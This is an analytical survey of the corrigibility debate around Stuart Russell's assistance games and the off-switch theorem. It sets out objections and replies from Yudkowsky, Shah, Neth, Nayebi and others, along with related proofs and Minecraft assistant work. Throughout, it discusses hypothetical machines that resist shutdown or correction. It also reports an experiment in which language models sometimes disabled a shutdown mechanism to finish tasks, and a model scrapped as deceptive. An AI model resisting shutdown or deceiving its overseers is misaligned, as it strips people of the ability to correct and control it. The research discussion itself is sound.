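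Russell's last reply allows for some error in the prior, which might exclude people's true utility function but include one very close to it. If maximising that one gave people at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than if they had pursued their goals unaided, and switching the machine off would be a mistake. But Russell's figure measures how good the outcome is, and a small error in a goal can do great damage to the outcome, as in his own example of the orange sky, where the damage comes from leaving one item out of the goal.

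### Whether the proposal only moves the problem

Alexander's broader complaint was that designers must still get something right at the first attempt. Assistance games were supposed to spare them from writing down human preferences correctly, but they must now write down correct rules for working out those preferences. He described this as kicking the can "up a meta-level".

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, makes the same charge more sharply, calling Russell's proposal a "wrong-way reduction". In computer science, a reduction turns one problem into another, which is useful if the second is easier to solve. Ngo thinks that finding a learning rule that arrives at a desirable goal is just the problem of specifying a desirable goal in another form, and that the machine's uncertainty is a distraction. He had included CIRL in an alignment course he designed, but came to think this was probably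 a mistake.

Russell replied with an analogy. A person who is asked to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number could instead write down a method for calculating square roots and prove that it works. By Alexander's reasoning, Russell said, this would only move the problem, and computer science would never have made any progress.

Yudkowsky conceded that learning preferences is a step towards what he calls a sovereign, a machine so well aligned that nobody would need to stop it. He also thought that a rule capable of learning all human preferences could almost certainly be written as a much shorter computer program than the preferences themselves. But he said that nobody knows such a rule, and that having one would not make a machine accept shutdown. A machine with a perfect rule would not need an off switch, and he argued that if the programmers had left out even one line of code,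 the machine would not let them add it.

Russell's analogy answers the claim that replacing a problem with a method for solving it is never progress, but it is less convincing as a comparison with learning preferences. Everyone agrees on what a square root is, and anyone can check an answer by squaring it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that a machine's estimate of what people want cannot be checked against their behaviour in this way. The designer would need to justify the learning rule another way, and Russell has not yet shown how.

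*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the off-switch game. The game's result requires a machine that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and the paper calls building such a machine "a difficult open problem".

### How other researchers judged the dispute

Alexander declined to pick a winner, saying that both men knew far more than he did. He thought the dispute depended on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. He found Yudkowsky's replies convincing if it could, and Russell's if it could not.

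Some of Russell's students leaned towards Yudkowsky. Lawrence Chan, a PhD student at CHAI with Russell as one of his advisers, wrote that his own views were a lot closer to Yudkowsky's. He thought almost any prior and learning rule that people know how to write would soon produce a machine that refused to shut down. He said that a mistake in either is likely, and that people most need the machine to follow their instructions when there is such a mistake. He reported that another student had informally surveyed CHAI's graduate students and found that two thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. Chan did not say how many had answered. He also warned against treating CHAI as a team working on assistance games. By his estimate, fewer than half of its members focused on the risks of highly advanced AI, and perhaps a quarter of those worked on CIRL.

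Chan agreed with Russell that people want an off switch because they do not expect the machine to do what they want. He thought the off-switch game described that reason well but was a poor guide to building a machine.

Chan was borrowing an idea from Rohin Shah, who calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". Shah gives the name English poetry to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Neither is a method for building the machine. Shah argues that if an assistance game is read as a description of an ideal, it is not a flaw that the machine sometimes refuses to shut down. Similarly, parents who have a toddler's interests at heart do not kill themselves when the toddler, in a rage, wishes them dead.

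Shah also does not mind that the machine eventually pursues a fixed goal. People distrust fixed goals because they expect to specify them badly, but this machine would take a very long time to settle on one. If it had a billion years in which to improve the universe, a thousand years of learning would take up only a millionth of that time. The learning would be worthwhile if it had a better than one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the remaining years. Yudkowsky's answer depends on the machine reaching a point where further learning is no longer worthwhile, and by this reasoning that point comes very late.

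Waiting longer helps only if the machine interprets what it sees correctly. Shah acknowledges this, and accepts that a slightly wrong model of humans might still lead to catastrophe. But he doubts that designers could easily make a mistake so bad that the machine would find murder acceptable, because there is so much evidence that people do not want to be murdered. One reader objected that a machine which learns from people's actions would have to judge distant futures by how likely people are to bring them about. Hardly anyone is trying to write a program that would create utopia, so people's actions are weak evidence of how much they would like one. Shah replied that a realistic machine would also learn from what people say, and they can tell it that slavery is bad.

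The philosopher David Thorstad also doubts that a machine would ignore such clear evidence. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that a shutdown request should raise the machine's estimate of the chance that continuing will end in catastrophe. The machine could then prefer to stop, even if it had preferred to continue before the request. To predict otherwise, he says, critics must assume that the machine is badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. Thorstad is right that this assumption needs defending. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that nobody can yet write a learning rule that avoids the confusion.

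### Whether an off switch should cover the designers' mistakes

A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment, argues that fully updated deference is a weak objection to Russell's proposal. It starts from Yudkowsky's example, in which the machine gives the true utility function a probability of zero, a prior that any supporter of the proposal would reject. If the true function is one of the machine's candidates, the machine resists shutdown because it believes that people would do worse without it. If that belief is correct, shutdown would be bad for people, and if not, the problem is a false belief, which can undermine almost any approach to alignment. The post concludes that the objection combines two other problems: choosing a good prior and keeping a machine's beliefs accurate when developers are competing to build capable systems.

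Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked on learning from human feedback, replied that many of his colleagues would not set the prior aside because they expect designers to get it wrong. They had hoped that a machine willing to accept correction would let them avoid solving the whole problem of learning human values, and Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty about preferences does not achieve this. Carey had similarly required that an off switch still work when the designers have made a critical error.

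Christiano also described Russell's reply to him in conversation. As Christiano understood it, Russell accepted that learning people's values might be very hard in the long run, but thought that cognitive science might keep up with AI, in which case designers would always have a model of people good enough for the machines of the day. Christiano found this mostly plausible if the approach only had to work for a short time or if AI did much of the cognitive science. This version of Russell's position requires people to be able to install an improved human model in a machine that is already running, though it does not require the machine to defer forever. Yudkowsky expects the machine to resist that kind of change.

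A comment on Freedman and Gleave's post about repeated off-switch games points out that an assistance game lets people correct the machine's beliefs about its objective, but gives the machine no reason to let them correct the way it forms those beliefs. Russell's argument therefore holds if the machine's prior includes something close to the truth, its model of humans lets it interpret the evidence well enough, and it does nothing irreversible before it has learned. Under those conditions the machine may still refuse to shut down, but people lose little when it does. Yudkowsky's argument requires a machine that can learn without submitting to the switch, expects to outperform people, and is heading for a goal far from theirs. If only the first two conditions are met, he is still right that the machine may resist, but its resistance is not a disaster.

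A machine can also be impossible to correct in practice even when its prior includes the truth. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, neither of the person's possible next moves can stop it from building that shape, because both moves fit that shape. The robot is interpreting her moves as if she were working alone. If it treats them as deliberate signals instead, she can steer it to the right shape with a single move. The example is about guiding a robot rather than shutting it down, but the remedy is the same as in Russell's paperclip game.

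One suggested repair is to keep the machine permanently unsure by setting a minimum level of uncertainty or having it gradually discount old evidence. The machine would then never finish learning, but it might still prefer to learn without letting people switch it off. It would also be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value for the human, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

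Yudkowsky has not changed his mind. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces material that accompanies his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes a machine that works out what it will eventually learn and then ignores the "frantically waving humans" who say they set it up wrong. MIRI had held workshops on how to design a machine without this flaw, but none of the mathematicians who attended found a good answer.

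Other researchers have tried to make deference independent of what the machine learns about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts changes to that goal. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides the machine's utility function into five parts and ranks deference and keeping the switch available above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them.

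## What the off-switch proof covers, and whether it applies to trained neural networks

Russell's argument that uncertainty makes a machine defer rests on the off-switch theorem. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he calls this uncertainty "crucial" to building provably beneficial AI systems "of arbitrary intelligence". But the theorem covers one decision, put to a person who never errs. Later work has examined how far its result holds for more realistic machines and people.

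### What Russell says can be proved

In *AI*, a July talk to AI safety researchers, Russell (2024) said he had spent more than a decade looking for a mathematical problem whose solution would be certain to please people, however good the machine was at solving it. He offered the assistance game as a candidate, and thought that "under certain assumptions we can prove" that people will be happy with the result. A machine that plays the game well would defer to people, avoid changing anything it was unsure they wanted changed, and let them switch it off.

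Russell also said that researchers still had to work out how real people's irrationality affects the game, how to stop machines from satisfying preferences by manipulating them, and how to deal with many people and many machines at once. He expected that machines that were all trying to help would not get in one another's way, but nobody had yet stated this as a theorem or proved it.

In 2026 Russell spoke more about what companies should have to prove. In a January interview, Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said they must show that their systems are safe and benefit people, but admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his October interview with The Information, he said that machines that know exactly what people want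 are an unattainable goal, and that he regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014.

This does not retract the proposal in *Human Compatible*, since Russell's machine is supposed to work without exact information about what people want. But any guarantee then has to hold while that information is incomplete, so it depends heavily on how the machine learns and how it uses an answer.

### When the machine may mishear the answer

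Neth argues that the off-switch theorem requires a rational human and a machine that maximises expected utility, is certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and correctly infers the human's preferences from her answer.

Designers might prefer a cautious machine, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, to one that maximises expected utility. Neth points out that a cautious machine sometimes does better by its own standards if it avoids information, because the information might mislead it. The same can happen with a machine that represents its ignorance by a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

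It is also hard for a machine to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating takes an impractical amount of computation in large problems, and any physical machine can malfunction, which a sufficiently advanced machine would know. If a machine gives any probability to updating wrongly, there are situations in which it should refuse free information. This breaks the guarantee but does not make refusals common, because the machine would refuse only when the expected harm from misusing the information exceeded the information's value.

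Neth's objection about reading the human correctly has the most practical force, and a return to the hotel booking shows why. Take the version in which its value to Alice lies between −10 and 90, which means a 90 per cent chance of a benefit averaging 45 and a 10 per cent chance of a harm averaging 5. Now suppose that the machine takes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, with probability p. Asking is then worth

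0.9 × (1 − p) × 45 + 0.1 × p × (−5) = 40.5 − 41p

Booking without asking is worth 40, so asking is worse once p exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Russell's original range gives a very different threshold.

| Value of the hotel to Alice | Book without asking | Ask first | Asking is worse when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41p | about 1.2% |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26p | about 31% |

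Such errors could come from a noisy microphone, or from Alice lying about what she wants or deceiving herself. Neth doubts that designers could simply build a machine to ignore this possibility, because a machine that never allowed for people misleading it would be bad at many useful tasks.

At an error rate of 2 per cent, the machine still has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer, but it has no reason to obey it either. If it hears a no, there is about a 16 per cent chance that she likes the hotel. Booking anyway is worth about 2.8 on average, because a good booking gains far more than a bad one loses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had likened deferring to acquiring free information, but Neth shows that the two can differ, because deferring also binds the machine to act on what it hears.

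Both thresholds follow from a general rule. Let G be the chance that the action is good multiplied by its average benefit if good, and L the chance that it is bad multiplied by its average harm if bad. Asking is better than acting only if the error rate p is below L / (G + L). Therefore, for any error rate above zero, a machine that is confident enough of doing good will act without asking.

However, L depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a machine assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to a plan being worth 40 and a 0.1 per cent probability to it causing a loss of 10,000. L is then 10, and asking is better than acting without asking until about one answer in five is wrong. So errors in communication need not stop a machine from asking about a dangerous plan, provided its estimates include the danger.

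Neth's main complaint is that whether the machine defers to people depends on its prior. Like Alexander, he objects that designers must still get something right, here the prior, which he presumes is as hard to specify as the objective. He uses Russell's example of a machine whose plan to fix the climate would turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that the plan is good, and slightly unsure that it will understand people's answer, it goes ahead without asking.

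A referee of the paper suggested that such failures might be very rare. Neth replied that a single failure could be irreversible, and that people mislead others about their preferences too often to assume the failures are rare. He does not estimate how often they would occur, and the two hotel ranges show how much any estimate would depend on the prior.

Neth thinks anyone trying to prove AI beneficial faces a dilemma between strong assumptions, which allow interesting theorems but may not hold for real machines, and weaker ones, which cover more machines but support weaker conclusions. He leaves open whether some set of assumptions in between would avoid both problems.

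### When each side knows something the other does not

The original theorem also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, dropped this assumption and kept the human perfectly rational. In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has obtained some code for the job, which is compatible with only one of the versions, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs if the code runs:

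| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. She should refuse on version 1.0, since the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1.

They can do better if the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which could crash her computer. She still refuses if her computer runs version 1.0 and agrees if it runs version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other plan does as well. The machine acts without asking her half the time, even though it shares her goals exactly and she makes no mistakes.

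Garber and colleagues found cases where, counterintuitively, telling the human more or the machine less makes the machine defer less often. Letting the two exchange a limited message can also have this effect. The machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the machine knows. But Russell's book is about machines more capable than people, which will probably know a great deal that their owners do not.

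The woman with the files is better off because her machine does not always ask before acting. But she can observe only its behaviour, and a machine with the wrong goals might also act without asking. She could not tell from that alone whether her machine had the right goals.

### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi looks for a proof that does not depend on what the machine believes about human preferences. His machine gains a point for waiting for approval and loses one for acting without it or switching itself off. This rule has the highest priority, followed by keeping the switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task.

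In a single round, this machine always waits, whatever each side knows and even if the human is not fully rational. In the example with the files, always waiting would reduce the average payoff from 1.75 to 1 if the machine could not communicate. But Nayebi's machine can send messages, so it could tell the woman which version the code was for. She would then run the code only when it worked, and the average payoff would be 2.

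Nayebi proves that a machine can meet his conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that shutting down is not itself harmful on average and that the human stops the machine whenever stopping has the higher expected value, which is a lot to expect of a person.

A real machine would also have to learn these scores from data. Nayebi proves that in one round, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in the machine's scores and planning. But his theorem uses the largest scoring error across every possible history, including situations the training data never covered. He presents keeping this error small as an ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting good data, though it is also one of the hardest problems in making AI reliable.

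His theorem for many rounds is more restrictive than it looks. It requires each safety margin to exceed an amount that grows with how much the machine values later rounds. Given how he defines the margins, this is possible only if the machine values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. A machine that gives future rewards so little weight has much less reason to resist shutdown anyway.

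### The fit with deep learning

All these proofs describe a machine that has explicit probabilities and chooses the action with the best score. Companies build their leading systems by deep learning, adjusting the numbers inside a large neural network until it does well on training data. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind large language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. Alexander made the same point in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, saying he could find no natural place in the training process to insert uncertainty about what people want.

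Rohin Shah gives this as his main reason for not working on assistance games, although he thinks they are a good framework. He describes deep learning as a search through possible programs for one that scores well, with the intelligence in the program that the search finds. To be safe in Russell's way, that program would itself have to keep track of its uncertainty about people's wishes and reduce it by watching them. But training constrains only what the program does on the training examples. Many programs would behave identically on those examples, only some would reason as Russell wants, and nobody knows how to specify which one the search finds.

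Richard Ngo and Lawrence Chan also considered assistance games a poor fit for deep learning, though Ngo's objection that they are a "wrong-way reduction" would apply to any kind of AI. Alex Turner said, with moderate confidence, that they are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. Shah does not go that far, because he regards assistance games as a proposal about what an AI system should do and deep learning as a way of getting a system to do it, so researchers can use both. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT confirm the prediction that AI would take the form of an assistant, but doubts that research on assistance games contributed much to that outcome.

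Russell answered the objection in his 2022 exchange with Alexander and Yudkowsky. He said that people do know how to build machines that play assistance games, just not with deep learning alone, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. His example was AlphaZero, a chess and Go program that uses a trained network but chooses its moves by an old-fashioned search through possible continuations.

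Yudkowsky accepted that such systems can pursue a simple goal in a precisely defined world. But he did not know whether a system trained this way would keep its goal if it became generally intelligent and began, for instance, to build other AIs. He also said that programmers can define a goal only in terms of what the machine's sensors detect or a world they fully understand. They can reward a machine for making a webcam image look a certain way, but they do not know how to give it a goal about the actual paperclips in front of the camera.

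AlphaZero is good evidence against the claim that learned and programmed parts cannot work together. It does less to resolve Yudkowsky's second doubt, because the rules of Go define exactly what counts as winning. In an assistance game, the goal is whatever a particular person wants, which is harder to specify than a paperclip.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that if the human is only roughly rational, a machine will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function. A standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate does not meet this condition, but designers could train a network to represent its uncertainty.

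Benavoli and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. The experiment shows that models trained in the usual way do not reliably let people switch them off. It is not evidence against Russell's theorem, because nobody had built these models to play an assistance game.

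By 2024 Russell was arguing more bluntly that the industry had chosen the wrong technology. In his July talk he imagined an aviation industry that had given up on aeroplanes and bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. The breeders ask for a safety certificate, but the regulator objects that the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. The breeders then successfully lobby Congress to abolish the safety rules. Russell thinks AI companies that say they cannot make confident statements about the safety of their systems have put themselves in the same position.

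Russell thought large language models might be a detour on the way to human-level AI. He also thought they posed a danger that the standard model does not, because a network that learns to imitate people is likely to acquire human goals and pursue them for itself, as when a chatbot tries to persuade a user to marry it. He wanted researchers to build AI from parts they understand, so that they could analyse a whole system as engineers analyse a nuclear power plant. Since "safe" is too vague to prove, he suggested that developers should first have to prove their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers.

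These would be useful guarantees, but they are much narrower than a proof that people will be happy with the result. Russell also concedes most of what Shah said in his answer to him. If trained networks are the wrong technology, the theorem offers no assurance about them. The proposal then depends on someone building a competitive alternative or on governments forcing companies to look for one. Russell said that assistance-game machines were still "some distance away" from replacing ChatGPT.

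The strongest systems of late 2026 are still trained neural networks. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell commented, "I think it's about time." According to InternetUA, he also called for governments to certify models before release, as they do with passenger aircraft.

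### Solving assistance games in practice

Researchers who accept the assistance game as a description of good behaviour still need a way to compute that behaviour. The machine has to consider many possible goals and how the person's actions would differ under each. In his 2024 talk, Russell reported progress in the building game Minecraft, where he said an assistant did quite well at working out what a player was starting to make and helping. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues published AssistanceZero, a method for solving assistance games in Minecraft.

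This work answers the complaint that assistance games are too hard to solve outside toy examples. It provides less evidence about safety, because a player can remove a misplaced block and a Minecraft assistant gains nothing by deceiving the player or preventing her from switching it off. It also doesn't show what such an assistant would do if its prior gave zero probability to what the player wanted.

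AssistanceZero came without a proof that it plays optimally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee, for a simplified game that repeats over many rounds. Russell is again a co-author. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

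They need a rule for what she does given each preference, and a rule for how the assistant responds to each of her actions. With ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are already 10²⁰ pairs of rules, far too many to try one by one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid trying them all by showing that the problem has diminishing returns. The more useful responses the assistant already has, the less another one adds. This let them adapt known methods for problems of this kind.

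Over many rounds, their algorithms earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned. The total shortfall below this level grows roughly in line with T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the human and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the total grows only with the square root of T. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the total shortfall would be 100 with a code and 1,000 without one.

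Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that a huge class of problems has fast randomised solutions that most computer scientists believe don't exist. This limits what anyone can guarantee across all games, but an assistant may do much better in a particular one. "Provably optimal" here means that no efficient algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee, and the result can still fall more than a third short of the best possible.

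The guarantee also concerns total reward. A catastrophe in this model is a round that earns 0, so an assistant could cause several and still meet the 63 per cent. The human has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real people would not do. The assistant learns the reward after every round, whereas Russell's machine has to infer what people want from their behaviour. The model has no off switch, and it fixes all the human's preferences before play begins, so the assistant cannot manipulate them.
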